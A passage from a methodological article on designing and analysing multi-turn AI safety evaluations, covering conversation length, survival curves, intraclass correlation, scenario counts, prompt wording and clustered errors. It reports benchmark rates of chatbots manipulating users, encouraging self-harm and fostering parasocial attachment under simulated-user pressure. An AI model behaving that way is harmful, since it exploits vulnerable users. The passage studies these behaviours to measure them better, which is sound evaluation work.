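Some of the best evidence on conversation length comes from tests of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,300 settings, each with a user persona, a matching companion character and a scenario that invites one particular harmful behaviour, such as manipulating the user or encouraging self-harm. A simulated user pressed the target model towards that behaviour. The researchers ran every setting with ten target models at one, three, five and seven turns, starting a new conversation for each length. A judge model labelled a dialogue unsafe if any reply showed the harmful behaviour. The table gives the percentage of unsafe dialogues for six of the models and the average for all ten.

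| Target model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24 | 3.50 | 5.09 | 5.39 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63 | 10.30 | 14.78 | 18.45 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.72 | 6.93 | 8.44 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49 | 6.98 | 8.21 | 8.12 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.73 | 8.42 | 10.13 | 9.62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02 | 40.49 | 51.30 | 57.91 |
| Average of all ten | 9.80 | 19.71 | 25.08 | 28.14 |

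The average failure rate nearly triples between one turn and seven, and the differences between models change too. With about 1,290 dialogues per model, the one-turn rates of MiniMax-M3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash are too close to tell apart. At seven turns, MiniMax-M3 fails about twice as often as the other three. GPT-5.6 Luna has the lowest rate at every length, so one turn would have been enough to identify the safest model, but not to separate MiniMax-M3 from the other three.

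The failure rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash is slightly lower at seven turns than at five. It could fall because the seven-turn dialogues were new rather than extensions of the five-turn ones, in which earlier failures would still count. The differences are well within sampling error.

Of the seven-turn dialogues that Liao and colleagues found unsafe, only 16.42 percent failed at turn 1, while 43.56 percent first failed after turn 3. The turn 1 figure doesn't quite fit the table. It implies that about 4.6 percent of all seven-turn dialogues failed at turn 1, yet 9.8 percent of the one-turn dialogues were unsafe. These two rates should be about equal, because the simulated user's instructions do not mention the planned length.

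The judge is a more likely cause. It labels each dialogue by its worst reply and quotes evidence for that label, and the researchers used those quotations to identify the turn where the first failure occurred. If a mild failure comes before a flagrant one, the judge may quote only the flagrant one, which would make the first failure appear later than it was. Evaluators who need to know when the first failure occurs should have the judge label each turn separately.

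*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) found that a behaviour can take more than one turn to appear even when the user applies no pressure. Its benchmark, AnthroBench, has a simulated user hold 960 friendly five-turn conversations with each of four models. Three judge models look for behaviours that make a chatbot seem human, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. For 9 of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn.

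This is a good reason not to rely on one-turn tests, but it doesn't show that the behaviour becomes more likely as a conversation goes on. If a behaviour had the same 10 percent chance of appearing at every turn, about 76 percent of its first appearances in five-turn conversations would still come after turn 1, because four of the five turns do. Similarly, a constant risk of 4.6 percent per turn would produce CompanionSafe's 28 percent total, with the same 16 percent of failures at turn 1. To show that the risk rises, an evaluator has to compare the failure rate at each turn among conversations that had no failure before that turn.

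### What happens in the turns

CoMPASS, the test of parasocial attachment, tracks scores turn by turn. The table shows results for each model's 20 conversations in which the simulated user applied all three kinds of pressure. The slopes are the average change in score per turn, on a scale from 0 to 3, for anthropomorphism, attachment and dependency, in that order. The last column gives the median turn at which a score first reached 2, which Singh and colleagues call capitulation. A dash means the score never reached 2.

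| Target model | Slope per turn | Median turn of capitulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .00 / −.02 / −.08 | – / – / – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .01 / −.01 / −.06 | – / – / – |
| GPT-5 nano | .03 / .04 / .04 | 5 / 8 / 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | .00 / .00 / −.01 | 5 / 8 / – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .15 / .15 / .08 | 6 / 5 / 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .34 / .31 / .16 | 5 / 7 / 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | .29 / .32 / .17 | 5 / 5 / 7 |
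| Grok 3 Fast | .22 / .23 / .10 | 5 / 4 / 7 |

When scores rise during a conversation, a longer conversation gives a higher average. If the rise is steady, each additional turn raises the average by half the rise per turn. Gemini 3 Flash's anthropomorphism score rises by .34 of a point per turn, so each additional turn adds .17 to its average. GPT-5.3 Chat's score doesn't rise, so the gap between the two models depends on the length of the conversation. Gemini's rise can't continue for long, because at that rate a score would cross the whole scale in about nine turns.

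When chatbots capitulate, the median turn ranges from 4 to 8, but the script partly determines those numbers. For anthropomorphism, five of the six medians are exactly 5. The script's middle stage begins at turn 5, when the simulated user must invite the chatbot to choose a name for itself and supply one if it declines. The simulated user also knows how many turns are planned. In one trial run, Singh and colleagues spread the same stages over 36 turns, and by the end Grok 3 Fast was calling the user "my beloved". Capitulation would probably come at a later turn number in conversations that long.

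The medians also seem to leave out conversations that never reached the threshold. GPT-5.3 Chat's average scores are low and flat, which would be unlikely if it had capitulated by turn 5 in half of its conversations.

An experiment on computer code shows more directly that the number of turns doesn't fully describe a conversation. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, rewrote single programming requests as three-turn conversations with the same final goal and ran the same tests on the resulting code. Claude Opus 4 wrote correct and secure code for 51.9 percent of the single requests. Over three turns, that rate fell to 47.7 percent when the later turns asked it to reorganize the code, 41.7 percent when the user changed the requirements, and 30.8 percent when the user added features one at a time. The researchers found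 that the greater amount of text alone could not explain the decline.

Preference benchmarks can vary the length of a conversation without changing the number of scored turns by grading only the last reply. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) took questions from a single-turn benchmark and placed related questions before them, with earlier answers written by GPT-4 so that every target model faced the same history. A judge then compared the final reply with a reply to the same question asked alone, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean no difference. GPT-5 Chat's reply in conversation beat its own single-turn reply 40.2 percent of the time, and Qwen 3 8B's did so 53.2 percent of the time. Win rates fell as conversations grew longer. The test stopped at eight user turns because a longer one would also have measured how well models handle long texts.

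Evaluations work best when they fix the number of turns in advance and report results for each length separately. If one target model's conversations average six turns and another's average twelve, a difference in their mean scores could come from the models or from conversation length.

### Conversations that end without a failure

Survival analysis keeps conversations that never fail in the data as censored. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to nine models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight attempts to talk them out of the answer. The hazard h(t) is the chance of a first failure at turn t among conversations still safe when they reach it. The chance S(t) of getting past turn t without a failure is then

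S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × ⋯ × [1 − h(t)]

A conversation that stays safe for all eight turns counts in the denominator of every turn's hazard but never in a numerator. A conversation that ends after turn 5 for an unrelated reason counts only in the first five denominators. Statisticians call the resulting estimate a Kaplan–Meier curve.

The averages in CompanionSafe give a rough example. After one turn, 90.2 percent of dialogues are safe, and after three turns 80.3 percent are, so the hazard over turns 2 and 3 together is 1 − .803/.902, or 11.0 percent. It falls to 6.7 percent over turns 4 and 5 and 4.1 percent over turns 6 and 7. The hazard can fall even if models don't become more resistant, because the most vulnerable combinations of model and setting fail first, and the remaining dialogues are increasingly those where the model is less likely to fail. The hazard also falls within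 a single model. For Qwen3-32B, it is 22.7, 18.2 and 13.6 percent over the same pairs of turns.

Analysts often sum up the difference between two groups in a single hazard ratio, which assumes that the ratio is the same at every turn. Li and colleagues found that this assumption failed for several measures of how far the user's messages had drifted in meaning. It would also be a poor assumption for comparing MiniMax-M3 with GLM 5.3 Flash. MiniMax-M3's estimated hazard is lower than GLM 5.3 Flash's at turn 1 but about 60 percent higher over turns 2 and 3, so the full curves are more informative than a single ratio.

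Conversations that never fail can make up most of the data. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for a larger one. Of 84,540 runs, 82.4 percent lasted to the end. About a third of the others ended at the first step, so the average time to failure among failed runs would be based on a small, unusual group.

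Agents in that experiment also gave different reasons for late failures than for early ones. When they gave in during the first six steps, 42.6 percent of the reasons they wrote down were about impulse or craving. In the last six steps, only 16.0 percent were, while 42.4 percent were about weighing costs against benefits and 19.7 percent were about fatigue. These written reasons may not be the real causes, but they suggest that a longer test can expose new kinds of failure as well as more of the same kind.

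Early endings would be a problem for a survival analysis of CompanionSafe, as they are for CoMPASS. A safety filter on the simulated user's model cut off 262 of the 13,000 seven-turn attempts, and Liao and colleagues excluded them. A survival analysis could have included the turns before the cut-off, but the filter reacts to dangerous content, so it probably stopped the dialogues most likely to fail.

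No method can estimate the hazard at turns that nobody observed. Suppose 80 percent of conversations are still safe after 12 turns, which matches a constant hazard of about 1.8 percent per turn. If that hazard continues, only about 2 percent will be safe after 200 turns, but if it drops to zero after turn 12, 80 percent will be. The 12-turn data fit both possibilities equally well, so choosing between them requires either longer conversations or an assumption about how the hazard changes after turn 12.

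Even within the cap, a few conversations without capitulation prove little. Claude Haiku 4.5 never reached the capitulation threshold in its 20 conversations under combined pressure. If those conversations were independent, a model that capitulates 14 percent of the time would still get through all 20 without capitulating about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker still because the conversations share four personas.

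The documented cases of harm that motivated CoMPASS often involved months of daily use. The simulated user may open a turn as though days or weeks had passed, which lets the conversation touch on a long relationship. But the target model still has only a dozen exchanges to draw on, with no memory from earlier sessions, and the user has not changed over the supposed weeks. A team that wants to make claims about long-term use needs at least some conversations of that length, even if it can run only a few.

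### How much precision does another turn add?

Extra turns don't add precision to a score that records whether anything went wrong, because each conversation still yields one yes or no. In CompanionSafe, GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate rises from 16.9 percent at one turn to 49.8 percent at seven. Its standard error also rises, from about 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points, because a yes-or-no result varies most when both answers are equally likely.

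For a mean over turns, the gain depends on how alike the turns of one conversation are. Take a conversation with n turns. Each turn's score has a part that the whole conversation shares, with variance σ²(c), and a part of its own, with variance σ²(t), which here includes the judge's noise. Averaging shrinks only the second part:

Var(mean) = σ²(c) + σ²(t)/n

The intraclass correlation, ρ = σ²(c)/[σ²(c) + σ²(t)], is the correlation between the scores of two turns from the same conversation. If σ² is the total variance of one turn's score, then σ²(c) = ρσ² and σ²(t) = (1 − ρ)σ², so

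Var(mean) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The mean of m independent turns would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of turns:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

m equals the number of turns when ρ = 0, and equals 1 when ρ = 1, however long the conversation is. For values of ρ in between, m approaches 1/ρ as the conversation gets longer but never exceeds it.

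For conversations with the same persona, ρ for the overall CoMPASS score is about .19, based on the conversation and residual shares (18.0/(18.0 + 78.9)).

| Turns in the conversation | Effective number of turns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 3.9 |
| 24 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| No limit | 5.4 |

Twelve turns in one conversation give about as much precision as four independent turns. Extending the conversation to 24 turns adds the equivalent of less than one more, whereas a second 12-turn conversation adds another four. Eight three-turn conversations, also 24 turns in total, would be equivalent to about 17 independent turns. But they would miss the stages of the script where most of the capitulation happens, so precision alone can't determine the length. Once conversations are long enough for the behaviour to appear, adding more of them improves precision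 more than extending them does, and long conversations also cost more per turn.

Results are similar for the three separate scores, with 12 turns carrying as much information as 3.5 to 3.7 independent turns. Each target model's roughly 940 scored turns carry about as much information as 370 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the correlation and treated all 940 as independent would report a standard error too small by a factor of about 1.6, before counting any error from the choice of personas.

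However, the estimate of ρ is probably too low, because the residual also contains the script's trend over turns, which makes turns in the same conversation look less alike. If, for example, a third of the residual were a trend common to all conversations, removing it would also slightly raise the estimated variance between conversations, and ρ would be about .28. Twelve turns would then be worth about three, and a conversation of any length would be worth at most 3.5.

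The lower count means that additional turns would help even less, but the average would not necessarily be less precise, because the trend would no longer count as error. Singh and colleagues published the transcripts and scores, so another team could refit the model with a separate trend for each target model and condition.

### When the correlation fades with distance

The formula above assumes that turns 1 and 12 are as alike as turns 1 and 2. That is right if the turns are alike because they share a persona's mood or a subject. But likeness can also pass from one turn to the next and fade, as when a warm reply draws a warm answer. Analysts measure this with the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each turn's value and the one before it. If the autocorrelation φ fades geometrically, the effective number of turns for a mean is roughly

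n × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

With a lag-1 correlation of φ = .19, 12 turns provide about as much information as eight independent turns. That is twice as many as with a shared level of the same strength, and the number grows without limit as turns are added. Analysts usually calculate φ within each conversation after subtracting that conversation's mean, which removes the shared level. The lag-1 correlation can therefore be low even when ρ is high, so an evaluator needs to check both.

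In AnthroBench, Ibrahim and colleagues found that humanlike behaviours were more likely in a turn if the previous turn contained one. Earlier replies may influence later ones, but conversations about friendship also had more of these behaviours than conversations about planning a trip. Pooling the two kinds of conversation would produce the same pattern even if no reply influenced another.

Schessl measured this dependence in the same 202 conversations used above to show how pooled turns can mislead. Four German-speaking users held the conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. Their length ranged from 5 to 507 turns, with a median of 35. Across 66 measures, the mean lag-1 autocorrelation ranged from −.39 to .92. Much of this range came from how the measures were constructed. Running totals had the highest autocorrelation because each total includes the previous one, while measures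 of change from one turn to the next sometimes had negative autocorrelation.

The labels also tended to persist across turns. A judge model had marked each reply for manipulation and two other properties, and the typical autocorrelations of these labels were .35, .31 and .16. The grading may have caused some of this persistence, because the judge saw its own labels for the previous five turns. Evaluators who have a judge grade turns in sequence could create the same dependence.

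With all 11,639 turns pooled, 65 of 113 correlations looked significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. To check them, Schessl used the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole conversations. Schessl drew 202 conversations at random from the original 202, with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all, then recalculated each correlation from all their turns. The spread of the results over 2,000 repetitions shows how much a correlation depends on which conversations happened to be in the sample. Resampling whole conversations preserves the order of turns within each conversation and the similarity between them.

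Of the 65 correlations, 30 (46.2 percent) failed this check. Applying the multiple-testing correction directly to the dependence-aware results was stricter and left 30 findings instead of 35. One correlation that failed, between a running total and the manipulation label, was .186 over more than 11,000 turns, which would look like very strong evidence if the turns were independent. Subtracting each conversation's averages reduced it to .024. Conversations with high totals tended to have more manipulation, but within a conversation the two were barely correlated.

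A formula based on the lag-1 autocorrelations would have kept all 65 correlations, whereas resampling eliminated 30. This suggests that differences between whole conversations mattered more here than persistence from one turn to the next. Some of those 30 may still be real, because a test that allows for dependence has less power to detect a weak effect.

That share depends on the data. In a closely related analysis that excluded the user who supplied 79.1 percent of the turns, 27 of 40 significant correlations failed. Treating missing values at the start of conversations differently lowered the original share to 36.1 percent. A much smaller share of findings also failed on public collections of human conversations, where Schessl used simpler measurements: none of 23 on DailyDialog, none of 11 on MELD, and 1 of 19 on Switchboard. Each of these three collections had at least a thousand conversations,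 and their labels showed little or no positive persistence. On a fourth collection, of counselling sessions, 4 of 21 findings failed, and resampling whole recordings made the typical confidence interval 1.7 times as wide as resampling single utterances did.

Evaluators should not borrow Schessl's formula for the effective sample size when the result is an average score. It applies to a correlation between two series, and it uses the product of their autocorrelations:

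n × (1 − φₓφᵧ)/(1 + φₓφᵧ)

In Schessl's example, a measurement has an autocorrelation of .8 and a label has one of .33. For estimating the correlation between them, 200 turns are equivalent to about 117 independent turns. For estimating the mean of the measurement, only the measurement's own autocorrelation matters, and 200 turns are equivalent to 200 × .2/1.8, or about 22. The correlation is less affected because autocorrelation in one series has little effect if the other series has little autocorrelation. Using 117 for the mean would make its standard error less than half as large as it should be.

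If evaluators resample whole conversations, they don't need to choose a formula for each statistic, because they can calculate a mean, a correlation or a failure rate on each resample. This method assumes that the conversations are independent, which isn't true of conversations that share a user or a persona. A claim about new users requires resampling users instead. Four users, or the four personas in CoMPASS, are too few for more than a rough check.

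## How many scenarios and prompt wordings are needed?

An evaluator who wants more data can write new scenarios or reword existing ones. Adding a fifth persona to CoMPASS would have let Singh and colleagues sample a kind of user that the first four don't cover, while adding a fifth phrasing of the widower's opening message would have shown them only whether phrasing affects the score. Evaluators can reword either the text that the target model receives or the judge's instructions, and the two changes can have quite different effects.

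In the published data, adding scenarios usually reduces error much more than adding prompt wordings does, as long as all the wordings ask for the same thing.

### Scenarios that change the ranking

Even when two models face the same scenarios, their ranking can depend on which scenarios are used, because of the model-by-scenario interaction, σ²(ms). If one chatbot is firm with the widower but gives way to a lonely student, and another does the opposite, the choice of persona decides which looks safer.

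*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this interaction on questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Nine judge models scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) from 0 to 5. The variance between systems was .044, and the variance from the interaction between systems and questions was .286, over six times as large. If this interaction were the only source of error, Eρ² would reach .80 with 26 questions (4 × .286/.044).

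But more questions don't reduce the judges' disagreement about particular systems. With 30 questions and one judge, two systems had to differ by .63 of a point for the difference to be statistically significant. With all 80 questions, the threshold was still .54, and by the same formula an unlimited number would lower it only to about .47. Anand also collected 17 improvements that published papers had reported on MT-Bench. The median improvement was .17 of a point on the same scale, and all 17 were below the threshold. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, so a better panel would have a lower threshold.

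The choice of questions can matter as much as their number. Anand tested 71 new questions on five systems and kept the 38 that separated them best. In the main study, 30 of these gave a between-system variance of .456, ten times that of MT-Bench. The interaction variance also rose, to .474, but it was now about equal to the between-system variance, so five questions would bring Eρ² to .80 if the interaction were the only error. This kind of screening suits a ranking but not an estimate of how often a model misbehaves, because the evaluator has removed the situations where models behave alike.

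Which model ranks as safer can also depend on the benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models on four safety benchmarks, with four versions of the software around the model. In a generalizability analysis of five of the models, the model-by-benchmark interaction made up about 58.8 percent of the random variance. Three alternative analyses gave generalizability coefficients of .58, .37 and .00, all with intervals that included zero. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but these results give little support to a single ranking for "safety". Adding scenarios on sycophancy won't show how a model handles other hazards. Evaluators who want an overall ranking need to sample more kinds of behaviour. Otherwise, they can report each kind separately.

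### Why scenario variance differs between benchmarks

*CyclicJudge* estimated scenario variance for the same five models on MT-Bench and on MindEval, a test of mental health support. Each of MindEval's 50 scenarios is a ten-turn therapy session with a simulated patient. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10 and MindEval scores from 1 to 5, so the last column gives the MindEval variances converted to the MT-Bench scale.

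| Target model | MT-Bench | MindEval | MindEval, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | .034 | .17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .882 | .014 | .07 |
| GPT-5.2 | .634 | .021 | .11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .408 | .015 | .08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .393 | .005 | .03 |

The published variances are about 10 to 100 times smaller on MindEval than on MT-Bench, but the benchmarks' different scales account for a factor of about five. After rescaling, MT-Bench's scenario variance is still 5 to 16 times as large. *CyclicJudge* attributes the difference to the rubric. All MindEval scenarios use the same criteria, such as empathy and clinical appropriateness, and only the patient changes. MT-Bench covers eight categories of question, and a model that writes well may be poor at mathematics. This is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in length and how they combine grades into a score.

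The paper also describes scenario variance as the largest component of a single MT-Bench score, but its estimates support this only for Qwen and GPT-5.2. Residual variance is larger for the other three models.

Many alignment evaluations, like MindEval, use one rubric with many personas, so they may have low scenario variance too, as CoMPASS did across its personas. But scenario variance can also be low because the scenarios are nearly identical, in which case the score is precise only for a narrow range of situations.

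### The number of scenarios for a given precision

GPT-5.2's results on MT-Bench can serve as a worked example. Besides the scenario variance of .634, *CyclicJudge* estimated .076 for repeated conversations, .564 for the residual and .339 for differences in severity between judges. With n scenarios, one conversation on each and one judge for all of them, the error variance of the mean score is

(.634 + .076 + .564)/n + .339 = 1.274/n + .339

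A standard error of .1 on the ten-point scale is an error variance of .01. Without the judge term, reaching it takes n = 1.274/.01, or 128 scenarios after rounding up. A standard error of .05 would take four times as many. Qwen 2.5 7B, whose scores vary more, would need 329 scenarios for a standard error of .1, so planning for the most variable model is safest.

With the judge term included, no number of scenarios is enough:

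| Scenarios | Standard error without the judge term | Standard error with one judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .50 | .77 |
| 10 | .36 | .68 |
| 20 | .25 | .63 |
| 38 | .18 | .61 |
| 80 | .13 | .60 |
| 128 | .10 | .59 |
| 510 | .05 | .58 |

Adding scenarios can't lower the standard error below √.339, or .58. It is reasonable to stop once the part of the variance that shrinks with more scenarios has fallen to a tenth of the judge term, which takes 10 × 1.274/.339, or about 38 scenarios. Adding any number beyond that would lower the standard error by less than 5 percent. If all five judges in the study graded every conversation, and the claim were only about that panel's average, the judge term would disappear and the residual would shrink to a fifth of its size. Reaching a standard error of .1 would then take 83 scenarios.

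An evaluation can need many conversations even when scenario variance is low. For GPT-5.2 on MindEval, the three variance components that shrink with more conversations add up to .275. Most of the noise comes from the residual, so the same precision relative to the width of the scale would take about 140 conversations, slightly more than on MT-Bench.

But the evaluator could hold those conversations on fewer scenarios with little loss. Halving the number of scenarios and holding two conversations on each raises the part of the error variance that shrinks with sample size by 50 percent on MT-Bench but only 8 percent on MindEval. New scenarios are never worse than repeats for estimating the mean, so repeats make sense mainly when scenarios are expensive to write or when the evaluator wants to measure how much conversations on the same scenario vary.

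### How much does wording matter?

Messing estimated how the wording of the target model's instructions and of the judge's instructions affects scores. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four wordings of the target model's instructions. The terms involving wording contributed 2.7 percent of the variance of the mean score (6.1 percent in a reanalysis on a logit scale, which suits right-or-wrong data), while the choice of questions contributed about 80 percent. On AILuminate, the safety benchmark, the wording of the judge's instructions contributed less than half a percent.

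These percentages are shares of the error that remains after averaging over several wordings. With one MMLU wording instead of four, the wording terms would be four times as large, or about 10 percent of the total.

The AILuminate figure of less than half a percent also covers only the effect that a wording has on all judges alike. A wording can make one judge stricter and another more lenient, and this interaction between wording and judge contributed a further 12.4 percent, even after averaging over five wordings and three judges. By the same formula, it would contribute about 40 percent with one wording and the same three judges, so the small AILuminate figure doesn't justify testing only one wording.

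A handful of wordings seem to be enough. On AILuminate, Messing projects that three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49 percent compared with one of each. Five wordings with eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5 percent, at more than ten times the cost.

On MMLU, the most efficient plan was to use all 200 available questions before adding any prompt wordings. Once the questions ran out, an evaluator with a single wording and no repeats could not reduce the error further, while averaging over wordings eventually halved it. A team with only a few dozen hand-written scenarios will run out of them early.

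### Which wordings are equivalent?

The MMLU result depends on excluding a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. Without that instruction, many responses ran too long and were cut off. If Messing had kept this wording and scored the cut-off responses as wrong, the wording share would have been 70 percent instead of 2.7 percent. An average over all five wordings would have measured both subject knowledge and the ability to guess the expected format.

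Wordings therefore have to be equivalent before an evaluator averages over them. Messing requires them to have the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Kishore similarly treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument. Evaluators should apply these rules before looking at the scores, though a pilot can reveal mechanical failures such as unreadable answers. If they drop a wording merely because its scores differ, they hide the variance they set out to measure.

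Some changes to a judge's instructions clearly fail this test. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), judges assessed how well AI agents used software tools. Replacing free-form instructions with a structured rubric raised one judge's agreement with a programmed reference by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points for one agent. The effect was smaller for a second pairing of judge and agent, and it reversed on hard queries.

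Anand found a similar effect on MT-Bench, where replacing a generic rubric with the benchmark's own template, ten-point scale and reference answers raised the share of variance due to differences between systems from 4.8 to 8.4 percent. An evaluator should use the better of two such grading setups rather than average them, because including the worse one would weaken the measurement.

Prompt wordings that aren't equivalent sometimes have only small effects, though an evaluator can't know this in advance. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared a basic prompt with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates document retrieval. The differences between the three, including interactions with the model, were small compared with other sources of variance.

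### Why some studies find large wording effects

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* that a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues found results from a single prompt to be fragile, based on 6.5 million evaluations of 20 models on 39 tasks. That study established the problem, but its figures describe older models.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to benchmark questions, such as adding typos, quotation marks or emotional phrases, and measured how often the answers went from right to wrong or back. These changes accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, the same benchmark where Messing found a wording share of 2.7 percent. Across benchmarks, a single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases.

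Much of the disagreement arises because Romanou and colleagues decomposed the variance of single answers, while Messing decomposed the variance of the average score. Suppose each of ten wordings makes a model fail a different fifth of the questions, and the model fails each question under exactly two wordings. The model scores 80 percent with every wording, so wording has no effect on the average. But all the variance in single answers comes from wording, because no question is harder than any other. The Brittlebench share also includes run-to-run variation, because the researchers ran each version only once, and they describe the share as an upper bound.

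That can't be the whole explanation, because average accuracy also fell. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Target model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding with symbols or spaces | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
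| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases, the changes most like Messing's wordings, did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Typos hurt every model, and padding especially hurt the smallest one. Romanou and colleagues accepted any change that kept the correct answer the same and removed no necessary information, but under Messing's rule a typo in the question would not count as a new wording, because it alters the inserted content. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language. An evaluator who gets wordings from a language model may therefore sample too narrow a range.

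In a multi-turn evaluation, the wording variations to include differ between the user's messages and the judge's instructions. If the evaluation makes claims about real users, the user's messages should include typos, which the evaluator can treat as part of the simulated user's writing style. The judge's instructions should vary only through careful rewrites, because nobody would deliberately give a judge a rubric full of typos. Multiple-choice results may not carry over to conversations in either case, because a stray symbol can change which letter a model picks, while a conversation gives the model several replies in which to show the same tendency.

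### Scenarios that come in families

The calculations above assume that scenarios are independent, but safety benchmarks often contain many prompts made from one template or several paraphrases of one attack. A model that resists one version will probably resist the others. As with turns in one conversation, the variance of the mean is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. Here m is the number of scenarios in each family, meaning those that share a template or attack, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family.

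*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of families of 25 prompts with a correlation of only .1 within each family. The design effect is 3.4, so 500 such prompts carry as much information as about 147 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling each template with different names and numbers. A small mathematics model attempted 100 problems at a time, drawn from different numbers of templates. The last two columns show how often 95 percent confidence intervals contained the score on the full pool. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole templates.

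| Source of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Ordinary interval | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The correlation within a template was about .74, so going from 5 to 10 problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2 percent. The design effect predicts that drawing the problems from 10 templates instead of 100 will multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. The factor was larger because the 100-template samples used up much of the available pool and therefore varied unusually little. With a correction for the limited pool, the prediction was almost exact.

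The correlation can be much lower. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu found a typical correlation of about .04 between tasks from the same repository. Even at that level, 40 tasks from two repositories provided only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Neither figure comes from safety conversations, so evaluators should estimate the correlation from their own pilot or from earlier models' results on the same scenarios. For a pilot, Qiu recommends several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

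After the evaluation, an analyst can use the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends. With N scenarios, scores x and an average score x̄, the standard error is

√[Σ over families (Σ within the family (x − x̄))²] / N

Summing the deviations within each family before squaring them preserves the variation they share, which would otherwise be treated as independent noise. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether language models share human illusions about time, clusters its errors this way because its 6,684 scenario pairs come from only 115 templates.

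Repeated runs of one scenario also form a family. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 6,750 runs per model but only 225 short scenarios, and the runs of each scenario were nearly identical. Treating the runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Correcting for families made no difference in the median case on Chatbot Arena, where users rarely submit the same prompt twice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median ratio of 1.000 between clustered and ordinary standard errors there.

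These methods need a reasonable number of families. With tasks from only two repositories, Qiu's cluster bootstrap interval contained the true value 53 percent of the time, and with one repository it never did, because there was no variation between repositories to resample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on clustered questions and found that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Another solution is to take ρ from earlier data and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On GSM-Symbolic, this raised coverage to at least 93 percent for the concentrated designs.

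Whether hazard categories count as families depends on the claim being made. If every version of a benchmark covers the same 12 hazards in the same proportions, and the claim is only about those hazards, the categories are fixed and add no sampling error. Qiu found this pattern on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where ordinary intervals contained the true value 58 percent of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between samples, and 99 percent of the time when the mix stayed fixed. But if the 12 hazards stand for harmful behaviour in general, the evaluator has a sample of 12, however many scenarios each one contains.

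## How much do simulated users and repeated conversations matter?

If an evaluator reruns a conversation with the same scenario, simulated user and target model, the transcript will be different and the score often will be too. Averaging scores over more conversations reduces this error. Replacing the simulated user can also change the score, and an evaluator can't measure that effect by rerunning conversations with the original one.

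### Transcripts diverge while averages stay stable

Unlike a fixed script, a live simulated user responds to each reply, which helps explain why small disturbances grew over the turns in *VitaBench*. If the target model mentions a product's price in one run and its warranty in another, the user will probably ask different questions, and the two conversations will then cover different subjects. The target model and the simulated user also both choose their words partly at random, so every turn adds new differences.

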